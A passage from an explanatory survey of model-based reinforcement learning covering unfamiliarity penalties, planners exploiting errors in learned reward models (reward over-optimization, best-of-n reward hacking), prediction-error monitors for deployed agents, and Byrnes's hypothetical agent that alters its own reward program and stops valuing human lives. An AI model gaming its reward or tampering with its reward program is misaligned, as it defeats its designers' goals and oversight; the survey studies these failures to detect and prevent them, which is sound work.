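Disagreement within an ensemble is another measure of unfamiliarity. Several models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, and are less likely to do so elsewhere. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used an ensemble in a planner called PETS, which samples imagined trajectories from the models and scores each plan by its average return. If one model out of five predicts a return of 10 and the others predict 2, the average is 3.6, so a single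 model's mistake has less influence. On Half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that doesn't use a world model.

PETS does not explicitly penalize disagreement between ensemble members. The world models in the Half-cheetah comparison above were PETS ensembles, so the denoiser's benefit was in addition to any benefit from the ensemble.

Explicit penalties became common in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without any new interaction. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

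$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalized model is a lower bound on its real return. Such a policy can do better than predicted, but not worse.

The guarantee requires a large penalty. Suppose that rewards are at most 1, that the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that $u$ bounds the error in the predicted probabilities. The proof requires a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.99/(1 - 0.99) = 99$, so an error bound of just 1% cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for a step. In practice, MOPO estimates the error from the model's own predicted variance. This estimate might be too low, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

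*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary. If the ensemble's disagreement about a state and action exceeds a threshold, the imagined episode moves to a "HALT" state with a large negative reward and stays there. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 benchmark datasets, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. Yu, Thomas and colleagues note that the softer penalty in MOPO lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while the HALT state prevents any return. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots.

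Disagreement between models is a poor guide for gradient planners. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that two models can happen to make the same prediction far from any data. Disagreement is zero there, and a planner that follows its gradient can get stuck. Suh, Yang and colleagues therefore returned to learning the gradient of the log density, as the denoiser does, but with noise that starts large and shrinks during planning. In theory, minimizing only this penalty leads to an actual data point.

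Their planner had a higher average score than MOPO on seven of nine datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The largest gap was on one of the Hopper datasets, where their planner scored 109.2 and MOPO scored 23.7. MOPO trains a policy while their method plans, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. On one dataset, simply imitating the recorded actions scored 75.3, while their planner scored 36.2.

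### Diffusion models in offline reinforcement learning

A VAE tends to blur distinct behaviors into an average, which makes its reconstruction error less informative. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise of many strengths and can represent several distinct behaviors at once. Its method, DOSER, adds noise to an action, removes it in a single step given the current state, and measures the distance to the original action. A second model does the same for states. DOSER flags an action or state as unfamiliar when its error exceeds a set percentile of the errors on the training data.

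In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, reconstruction error separated familiar from unfamiliar actions, while an ensemble often classed unfamiliar actions as familiar. Reconstruction error also detected unfamiliar actions better than a VAE-style detector on every D4RL dataset tested.

DOSER penalizes some unfamiliar actions and gives others a bonus. It uses a dynamics model to predict the state an unfamiliar action would lead to. The action gets a bonus if that state is familiar and has a higher estimated value than the state the best familiar action would lead to. The next table shows average scores across nine locomotion datasets.

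| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uniform penalty on unfamiliar actions | 91.6 |
| Penalty only on those judged harmful | 92.1 |
| Penalty and bonus (full DOSER) | 93.2 |
| A2PR, the best competing method | 93.0 |

The full method scores only 0.2 points higher than A2PR, so better detection hasn't produced a large lead here. Treating unfamiliar actions selectively adds 1.6 points over penalizing them uniformly, which is a modest gain but suggests that some of them are worth taking.

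DOSER's test for a good unfamiliar action also has a weakness. An action passes if its predicted state is familiar and has a high value, but a planner that exploits errors in its model produces such predictions too. The risk is smaller for DOSER because it predicts only one step ahead and doesn't search over long action sequences. Wang and colleagues still list dependence on the dynamics model as a limitation.

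### Can a poor detector make a useful penalty?

A finished plan can look entirely ordinary and still fail. Tian and colleagues found that some scores of predicted states, including the type Jing and Boularias used, performed close to guessing.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, found one reason this happens. They trained a world model on collision-free runs of a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. These runs contain little variety in steering near the obstacle, so the model's predictions there hardly depended on steering. As a result, it predicted familiar-looking states even for steering commands that appeared in none of the runs.

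Suppose that changing an action by one unit moves the true next state by 1 but the model's prediction by only 0.1. For an action two units away from a recorded one, the true state shifts by 2, while the prediction shifts by 0.2 and still looks familiar. If the model was exact for the recorded action, it is now wrong by at least 1.8. A better autoencoder wouldn't help, because the predicted state does resemble the data. An ensemble may not help either, because its members can share the same insensitivity to the action. In some of these tests, their disagreement fell as the action became less familiar.

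Yet a penalty, like the mismatch in the round-trip check, can help without identifying bad plans reliably. The best AUROC that Tian and colleagues found for any score of predicted states was 0.63, which is too low to flag bad plans reliably. But suppose that half of CEM's 300 candidates would work, that the scores of working and failing plans follow bell curves of equal width, and that CEM keeps the 30 candidates with the lowest scores. At that AUROC, about 21 of the 30 would work, compared with 15 if the score were useless.

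The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because CEM also ranks plans by predicted cost, which weakens the penalty's effect. With an AUROC of 0.55, there would be only about 17 working plans. With an AUROC of 0.47, which Tian and colleagues measured on Wall for the distance to the nearest training example, the penalty would slightly favor the failing plans.

The AUROCs may also understate how much a penalty can help. A planner compares candidates only within one problem, while an AUROC pooled over many problems also compares plans for easy goals with plans for strange ones. And the measured plans came from the end of a search that had already selected for ordinary-looking predictions, whereas a penalty applies from the first round, when the candidates still vary widely.

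Tian and colleagues' comparison of penalties supports this argument for disagreement. On Wall, their ensemble penalty clearly improved CEM's success rate, although the round-trip check improved it more. They tested the reconstruction scores only for sorting finished plans, so we don't know how much a reconstruction penalty would help on Wall.

The positive results of Jing and Boularias fit these findings. Their small datasets left large gaps, so bad plans probably passed through states that looked strange. When they decoded the imagined states into pictures, the pictures from plans made with the penalty were closer to what then happened. On Cube and Wall, most bad plans ended in states that looked normal, so a penalty on states alone can catch few of them.

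### Can the planner exploit the penalty?

The penalty comes from a learned network, whose errors the planner could also exploit. Boney and colleagues raised this objection themselves, but argued that the planner won't exploit the denoiser's errors because, unlike most density models, the denoiser learns the gradient of the log density directly. A planner that only follows this gradient has no separate familiarity score to inflate.

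This reply doesn't fully cover their experiments, in which they added the squared error to the objective and let the planner differentiate through the denoiser, having found no benefit from holding the denoiser's output fixed. The planner was therefore minimizing a score after all.

Suppose every recorded run avoids a post at 0 by steering to either −3 or 3, with both equally common, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At 2, the denoiser returns almost exactly 3, so the penalty is about 1. At 0, both sides are equally likely, so the denoiser returns their average, 0, and the penalty is 0. The score therefore rates driving straight into the post as perfectly familiar. A plan slightly off center moves toward 3 or −3 if the planner holds the denoiser's output fixed, but back to 0 if it differentiates through the denoiser.

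Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) made a related criticism of the original method a few months later in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*. Denoising error measures how steep the log density is, not how high, so it is the wrong quantity for a planner like CEM that only compares scores. They trained a network to output an energy, a number that is low where data are common, and used its derivative to remove the noise. On Half-cheetah, CEM scored 13,052 with the new penalty and 12,967 with the denoising penalty, a negligible difference given how much the returns varied, so the flaw apparently did little harm there.

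The reactor test supports the original reply better than the reply's own argument does. The plan still worked in the simulator after 10,000 gradient updates, so the planner hadn't found a damaging error in the denoiser, but this was one plan in one system. Neither the test nor the argument about gradients supports using a VAE penalty inside CEM. Autoencoders reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well, and CEM will tend to find them as it minimizes its objective.

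### What caution costs

A penalty for unfamiliarity also discourages good but untried plans. Yu, Thomas and colleagues give two reasons to plan beyond the training data: the recorded behavior is usually not the best possible, and the new task may differ from the recorded one. Jing and Boularias acknowledge a bias against unseen states, which they accept in exchange for reliability.

The drawback of staying near the training data is clearest when an agent learns from its own experience. With the denoiser's penalty, Boney and colleagues' agent learned to run on Half-cheetah within a couple of episodes, sooner than PETS did. But it stopped improving after about ten episodes, and PETS eventually overtook it. Boney and colleagues blamed a lack of exploration, and adding random noise to the planned actions improved the later results.

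Kidambi and colleagues' theory describes the cost for an agent that can't explore. Let $T$ be the time at which the best possible policy first enters the region that MOReL treats as unknown. Even with unlimited data from the same source, their bound on the lost return contains the term

$$\frac{2 R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The fraction is the largest possible difference in return between two policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, entering the unknown region after 10 steps allows a loss of up to 90% of that difference, while entering it after 500 steps allows less than 1%. This is a worst case, but it makes clear that caution is cheap when the best behavior stays near the data for a long time. MOReL can also mark a state as unknown when the model is accurate there, because it has no way to confirm the accuracy.

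A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily buy much safety. Yu, Li and colleagues had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three while a filter blocked unfamiliar actions. They tested three thresholds, each in 1,000 trials:

| Familiar cases accepted in calibration | Dropped the top block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% |

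Moving from 95% to 90% nearly halved the failures. Moving on to 80% hardly reduced them further and tripled the number of unfinished attempts.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty. They train an agent across many world models that are plausible given the data, and the agent uses its recent history to adapt to the one that fits. In a simple choice problem, the method worked well with low-quality data, where cautious methods failed. On standard benchmarks, it was competitive with the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven datasets. It needed imagined rollouts of several hundred steps because, without a penalty, shorter ones led it to overestimate values.

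A milder option is to aim for a little novelty. Di Palo and Valpola, two of Boney's co-authors, did this earlier in *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization* (2018), which gave the denoising penalty a target above zero so that the agent could alternate between familiar behavior and exploration. A planner can then use the same error to stay near its training data when mistakes would be serious, or to find new data when exploring is safe.

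## Can an agent plan against a learned reward model, and does reward error warn it in time?

A penalty for unfamiliar states guards against a world model that predicts the wrong future. But a planner can also predict a future correctly and give it the wrong score. In a thesis on planners like TD-MPC2, Evers (2026) says a planner can exploit errors in the reward model and value function as well as errors in the dynamics. Whether the agent can detect a wrong score depends on where its training rewards came from.

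PlaNet, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 learn from rewards that the environment supplies, such as the speed of a simulated cheetah, so a monitor can compute the reward error after every step. In deployment, this works only while rewards keep arriving, and a real robot may have no sensor for the quantity its reward measured.

For many tasks nobody can write the reward down as a formula, so designers learn it from people. Usually a person compares two clips, $A$ and $B$, and the designers fit a reward model $R$ to the choices:

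$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R(A) - R(B)))},$$

where $R(A)$ is the total reward over the clip. Another method uses demonstrations, and trains $R$ to score an expert's behavior above the agent's own. Either way, a deployed robot that finishes a movement gets a new camera image but no new human judgment. It has no $r_{t+1}$ to subtract, so it has no reward error.

The agent could still score the state it observes and compare that with the score of the state it predicted, $R(E(x_{t+1})) - R(\hat z_{t+1})$. This tests only the world model. If $R$ overrates some arm position by 5 points, both scores are 5 points too high and the error cancels.

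### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Over-optimization means pushing a learned reward so high that the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human judgments were too expensive. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preference labels. Best-of-$n$ selection keeps whichever of a language model's $n$ answers has the highest proxy score. As $n$ grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

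The gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $d^2$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the answers from what the language model normally writes. The peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at about 150 answers, and the whole gain is gone at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning against the proxy produced a similar rise and fall, but at larger distances.

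More preference data helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in an idealized setting the true gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $pM$ is 1,000, increasing $K$ beyond about 7.6 can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as much data raises it by only 14%. The bound assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, but curves of this shape also fitted experiments with language models, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

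### Planning against human preferences

Robot planners often have far fewer labels than language models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested MPPI with reward models trained on a few hundred to 2,000 comparisons. At each step the planner sampled 256 action sequences around the plan of a cloned policy, one trained to imitate recorded behavior. In the main tests the planner used the true simulator in place of a world model, so any gap between the learned and the true reward came from the reward model alone. The table gives true returns. "Gentle" and "hard" search use MPPI temperatures of 3 and 0.01.

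| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planning | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

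On Hopper, hard search did badly even with the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses later falls. The reward model explains little of that drop. On the other tasks, the same search that helped with the true reward did serious damage with the learned one. (Planning isn't always harmful. On a window-opening task, it improved the return with every number of labels.)

The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs of hard search, and in one recorded episode the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet the human labels for the drawer looked excellent by the usual measures. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, and the reward model's held-out accuracy was 0.97.

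The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs that the person found too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose labeled all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they dropped those 55 pairs and labeled the rest by true return, it never opened the drawer. A planner mostly compares similar plans as it searches, so it needs the close comparisons most.

This is also why the problem didn't show up in held-out accuracy. The drawer model with 500 synthetic labels had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with true returns.

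Bakshi and Bose also derive how much error a given search can tolerate. Let $w_i$ be plan $i$'s weight divided by the weight it would have if all $N$ plans counted equally, and let $\sigma_e$ be the spread of the reward model's errors over the candidates. The true gain from weighting can then fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

The square root is about 16 when all the weight is on the top plan of 256, and 1.7 when the weight is spread equally over the top 64. Suppose the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top plan then scores about 2.8 above average, and the top 64 score about 1.3 above average as a group. Taking the top plan therefore guarantees a gain only if $\sigma_e$ is below 0.18, while averaging over the top 64 guarantees a gain if $\sigma_e$ is below 0.73. These are worst cases,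 but they explain why a gentle search can be safe with a reward model that a hard search would exploit.

Simply choosing among sampled actions carries the same risk. With a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, picking the best of 16 noisy actions at each step gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for taking one noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every sample size.

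Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found a milder effect overall. They chose among a robot policy's actions using a simulator with deliberate errors, rather than a learned reward model. Over 60 tasks, choosing among 75 candidates raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator, but some tasks got worse. They also tried discarding every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. In one set of saved decisions, the number of selected actions that passed this filter but were unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

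### Can ensembles or outlier scores catch it?

Ensembles have had mixed success against this problem in language models, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). In Bakshi and Bose's tests, disagreement among five reward models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. Subtracting the disagreement from the score raised the return of hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, but only from 216 to 261 with human labels. It didn't help on the plate-slide task.

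Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use an outlier score in the reward model's own latent space. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers. Its error should be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract it:

$$R_{\text{cautious}} = R - \lambda \| P - T \|^2,$$

where $T$ is the reward model's features and $P$ the second network's reproduction of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, selection by reward alone peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

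The penalty alone, without a reward model, reached 80.3% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the second network's training data, the penalty alone scored 22.1%, the penalty and reward model together 11.0%, and the reward model alone 1.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers. That works well when the language model is usually right, but it might help less when a robot needs an unusual movement.

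A more direct check is to have someone rank some of the planner's own candidates. Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs to set the strength of the search. When they ranked the pairs by true return, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate-slide tasks, with 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. Planning was therefore safe, but no better than skipping it. For the model trained on human labels, this method turned the search off.

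A real robot would need a person to do the ranking, and a person who shares the reward model's mistakes can't detect them. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the ranking came from the author whose labels had trained the reward model, compared with all 10 when the other author did the ranking.

Labeling the planner's own episodes helped more. When half of the 500 synthetic labels went to these episodes, hard search scored 834 on the drawer instead of 504. Adding the ensemble penalty raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

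### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, also train the reward model where the planner goes. Their robot has a policy that imitates an expert, and MPPI searches for corrections to it inside a Dreamer-type world model. The reward model learns to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[R(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R(z)],$$

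so it gives high scores to latent states from the expert's runs and low scores to those from the agent's. The researchers keep updating it on the agent's latest attempts. If the planner finds a bad state with a high score, that state soon becomes an example of what to score low.

The system beat imitation alone on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Its performance didn't drop when it planned with 2,048 samples instead of the 256 used in training. This is the best evidence that over-optimization is avoidable, but it comes from the tasks used in training, so we can't tell from it what happens when conditions change and the reward model is no longer learning.

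*Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies a similar design to driving. The method learns a latent world model and a reward model from expert demonstrations. When the imitating policy begins to fail, MPC searches the latent space for actions that help the car recover. On the driving benchmarks nuPlan and CARLA, the planner consistently recovered from shifts that caused the policy to fail when used alone.

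That is an advantage over a policy that has only imitated good driving. But the reward model has to score recoveries from positions that good drivers rarely get into, and on the road the agent receives no actual reward to check those scores against.

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use CEM to search against the learned scorer of an existing driving planner. They report that the search adds only 1.9 milliseconds, so computing time is unlikely to limit how hard such a planner searches.

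### Ten points for a refused action

A world model can also predict rewards that don't exist. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had one language model play text adventures and also, with a different prompt, imitate the game. In an imagined run of the game *Detective*, the player was in a closet and tried to dance. The world model replied that dancing wasn't possible there, but added ten points to the score. The player then cited the ten points as proof that amusing actions earn points, and tried singing.

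One attempt in the real game would have exposed the mistake. The model had predicted ten points, so a reward of zero would have given a reward error of 10. But the imagined run did not use the real game, so the agent based its next choice on the false reward. A rule that any refused action earns zero points would also have caught the error, if someone had thought of it beforehand.

These runs were used to produce training data, not to choose moves in a live game, and Gou and colleagues don't estimate how common such errors are. They compared training with and without imagined observations on five games, measuring how much of the improvement from seeing past attempts a model kept after training. It kept 84% on average when the data contained no imagined observations, and 57% when each example contained one. In *Detective*, with imagined runs of up to 100 decisions, it kept only 19%. In one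 of the five games, the model kept more of the improvement when trained with imagined observations.

### Plans unlike any in training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers the same problem in agents far more capable than these. Byrnes imagines an agent with a world model, a planner and a learned value function, all of which keep learning after deployment. A separate program computes the rewards. The value function judges plans in terms of the world model's concepts, and the agent keeps acquiring new concepts.

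Eventually the agent can think of a plan that no past reward covers, such as altering its own reward program. The value function will still score that plan, but many value functions fit the same past rewards, and they can give the new plan completely different scores. Byrnes describes an agent that is helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, revises its world model and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. Reward error would give no warning of this if the rewards had matched the agent's predictions until then.

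A commenter on this argument objected to the claim that the value function would differ from the reward function, and pointed out that the two are supposed to differ. For an agent rewarded for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes agreed and changed the claim to say that the value function would differ from the *sum* of rewards.

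People also disagreed about whether such agents would keep learning after deployment, since much of the field trains on fixed datasets. Byrnes thinks they will have to, and another commenter noted that regular retraining would have much the same effect. Even if the agents stopped learning, the main problem would remain, because the value function would still have to evaluate new plans, with even less chance of correction.

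A more useful suggestion from the discussion was to require that the value function never be catastrophically wrong, rather than that it be accurate on average. This is the right standard for a planner because search tends to find the plans that the value function misjudges. Byrnes suggested letting the agent do nothing when a plan's expected value is negative, which is safe only if every catastrophic plan gets a negative value. Nobody has tested this account on the kind of agent it describes. The drawer experiments support its first step, that a learned score can fail on plans outside its training data, but not its conclusion that the result is catastrophic.

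### When reward error arrives

When the environment supplies rewards, errors in the model's reward predictions can reveal that the planner is exploiting the model's mistakes, or that the goal has changed. A planner favors actions whose rewards the model overestimates, so a long run of rewards below the predictions may be a sign of exploitation. The absolute error hides this pattern because it doesn't show whether rewards were above or below the predictions.

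Reward error can't reveal anything that the reward doesn't measure. For example, if a robot earns points only for delivering parcels, it can scratch door frames on the way and still have a reward error of zero.

It is also a weak check on a value function. The usual test compares the value of one state with the next reward plus the value of the next state:

$$\delta = r_{t+1} + \gamma v(z_{t+1}) - v(z_t).$$

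Suppose $v$ is 10 points too high in both states and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The two errors nearly cancel, so $\delta$ is off by only 0.1.

Reward error can also come too late to warn the agent. Suppose that a robot earns 1 point for delivering a glass at step 200 and nothing before then. At step 40 the glass begins to slip, and at step 45 it breaks. The model predicted a reward of 0 for both steps, and the robot receives 0. The first reward error comes at step 200, when the expected point doesn't arrive.

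With a penalty for breaking the glass, the reward error would appear earlier, at step 45, but still too late. The warning also comes too late for a driving agent that learns of a bad maneuver through the penalty for a crash, and for Byrnes's agent, whose value function changes only after the agent has done something bad. But the camera shows the glass slipping at step 40, so an error computed from the images could rise while the robot still has five steps to tighten its grip.

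## How does an agent turn prediction error into an alarm while it acts?

To catch a slipping glass in time, an agent has to keep predicting while it works, store the predictions and compare them with what its sensors report later. Domberg and Schildbach do this with DreamerV3. A trained agent would normally discard the parts of the world model that it doesn't need for acting, but their monitor uses the whole model at every time step:

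1. Encode the observation and update the memory, as the agent does anyway.
2. Run the world model 16 steps forward, with the policy choosing an action in each imagined state.
3. Decode the imagined states into observations and rewards, and store them.
4. Once the real steps have passed, compute the two average errors:

$$e^{\text{obs}}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} | \hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i} |, \qquad e^{\text{rew}}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} | \hat r_{t+i} - r_{t+i} |.$$

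The agent may not take the actions it imagined in step 2. If a push knocks a robot off course, its policy reacts, and the real actions differ from the imagined ones. The error then reflects both the push and the robot's response to it. That probably makes the monitor more sensitive, but the score no longer measures only the model's accuracy.

Averaging also delays the alarm. Suppose a fault adds an error of 1 to every step after it begins. When the first faulty step arrives, the newest complete score covers 15 normal steps and one faulty one, so it rises by 1/16. The score doesn't reach a threshold 0.5 above its normal level until the eighth faulty step, about 0.4 seconds into the fault on a robot that acts 20 times a second.

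### Four disturbances

In the two-legged walker test, the smoothed observation error stayed at or below 2 for 500 normal steps. After gravity rose by 50%, the observation error increased each time the walker fell, and the reward error also rose clearly. The predictions for the height of the torso and the left leg were visibly wrong, but those for the horizontal position of the right foot were still good.

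For the robot arm with the tripled gear ratio, a fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised a false alarm earlier in the run. The error was about 0.4 while the arm held the ball in place, and the fault raised it to about 1.0. But before the fault, the error had peaked at about 1.5 when the arm picked up the ball. Comparing each score with the score at the same point in a clean run, as Mittag and colleagues do, would help, but only if the robot does the task at the same pace each time.

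In the lunar-lander game, the agent receives only images, so the prediction error is also an image. The model had predicted that the lander would keep descending, so after the push, this heatmap of the error was bright at both the lander's actual position and its predicted one.

The last test used a real 600 g quadcopter that flew around the corners of a one-square-meter area. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed it above 0.5. In the real flight, someone hit the drone with a broomstick, and the error again peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level. But the normal error was higher and noisier than in simulation. The real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the predicted vertical velocity was wrong for the whole flight. A threshold has to be higher than such permanent errors, which makes new errors harder to detect.

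Reward error rose slightly when the simulated drone was pushed but fell slightly when the broomstick hit the real one. Domberg and Schildbach attribute this to the reward function, which gives small rewards for approaching a corner and a large one for reaching it. If the model predicts a reward of 10 one step too early, the reward error is 10 on two successive steps, although nothing is wrong. If a blow lands between corners, the error is close to 0 because the predicted and actual rewards are both close to 0.

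Domberg and Schildbach report a few example runs and give no detection or false alarm rates. Their tests show that the error can rise after a change, but not how reliably it does.

### What the average hides

Domberg and Schildbach also report that some changes were hidden by noise in the average error, although individual readings often changed noticeably. They don't list these cases, but their later paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), describes one. They put socks on the rear wheels of a model car to reduce its grip. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward dropped by about 20%. The average observation error hardly changed, even though the error for one reading, the car's angular velocity, had a large peak.

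An average error can reveal a small change in every reading more clearly than a large change in one. The drone's error is the average of the errors in 12 readings. Suppose these errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. If a local fault raises one reading's error by 5, the average rises by 0.42, which is only 1.4 of its standard deviations. If a global change such as stronger gravity raises all 12 errors by 1, the average rises by 1, or 3.5 standard deviations, although no single reading looks unusual.

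Monitoring both the average and the individual readings therefore makes sense, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 12 independent readings has a 0.1% chance of crossing its threshold on a normal step, the chance that at least one does is about 1.2%.

### Setting the threshold

The later paper by Domberg and Schildbach adds an alarm rule. The monitor keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of the observation error and the reward error. If either error is more than three standard deviations from its mean, the monitor raises an alarm, which starts retraining. The rule worked quickly in their examples, which included a four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg and the model car's move from simulation to a real track.

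A threshold of three standard deviations can still cause frequent false alarms when the monitor runs continuously. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one normal step in 740 would exceed the upper limit, or one every 37 seconds on average at 20 steps a second. Successive scores overlap, so false alarms would tend to come in bunches. A rolling mean can also hide gradual failures. If a motor wears out slowly enough, the threshold can rise along with the error, and the alarm may never sound.

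Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, instead choose a tolerable rate of false alarms per run. They trained a world model on normal runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data center. Their scores include the model's uncertainty and its latent prediction error. They smooth each score over 50 samples and keep the highest value from each run. They then set the threshold using the highest values from normal runs the model hasn't trained on. With 99 such runs and a tolerated rate of 10%, for example, the threshold would be the 90th smallest value.

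This method, conformal prediction, guarantees the false-alarm rate as long as new normal runs resemble the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues warn that wear, sensor drift or a change of operator can break that condition. The guarantee does not cover missed failures or how early in a run the alarm comes.

### Measuring surprise in latent space

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, try to avoid choosing a threshold at all. They use DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and compare latent states, so their main method needs no decoder. Because DreamerV2 predicts a probability distribution over latent states, they can't simply subtract one state from another. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

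$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)},$$

which measures how poorly distribution $Q$ stands in for distribution $P$. It is 0 when the two are identical, and large when $Q$ gives a low probability to something that is likely under $P$.

For this method it helps to separate the model's memory of earlier steps, $h$, from the current image, $x$. The model can estimate the current latent state in four ways: from both ($P_{hx}$), from the memory alone ($P_h$), from the image alone with a blank memory ($P_x$), or from neither ($P_0$). The estimate from memory alone is the model's prediction before it receives the image. The divergence between that prediction and the full estimate, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{hx} \| P_h)$, is the surprise, a form of latent prediction error. The monitor raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

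$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{hx} \,\|\, P_h) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P_{hx} \,\|\, P_0) - \mathrm{KL}(P_{hx} \,\|\, P_x).$$

The right side measures how much closer the image alone comes to the full estimate than a guess based on nothing.

One of their tests uses a door that no longer opens, even with the right key. Suppose, as a simplification, that the latent state records only whether the door is open. These made-up numbers give the model's probability that it is open after the agent has turned the key:

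| Information used | Normal door | Broken door |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and image | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Memory only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Image only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the normal door, the surprise is 0.02, below the limit of 0.40, so there is no alarm. With the broken door, the memory still predicts an open door, but the image shows a closed one. The surprise jumps to 1.76, above the limit of 0.33, so the alarm sounds.

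Nobody has to tune the limit because the monitor recalculates it from the same model at every step. If the image alone gives a worse estimate than no information, the limit is negative, and the alarm always sounds because the surprise can't be negative.

But this doesn't make the limit correct. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive it for an ideal model whose surprise has fallen to zero in training, and they call it a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. KL divergence isn't a true distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed. The method also depends on estimates made with a blank memory. A model normally needs these only at the start of an episode, so they may be less reliable for images from the middle of one.

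### The decoded version

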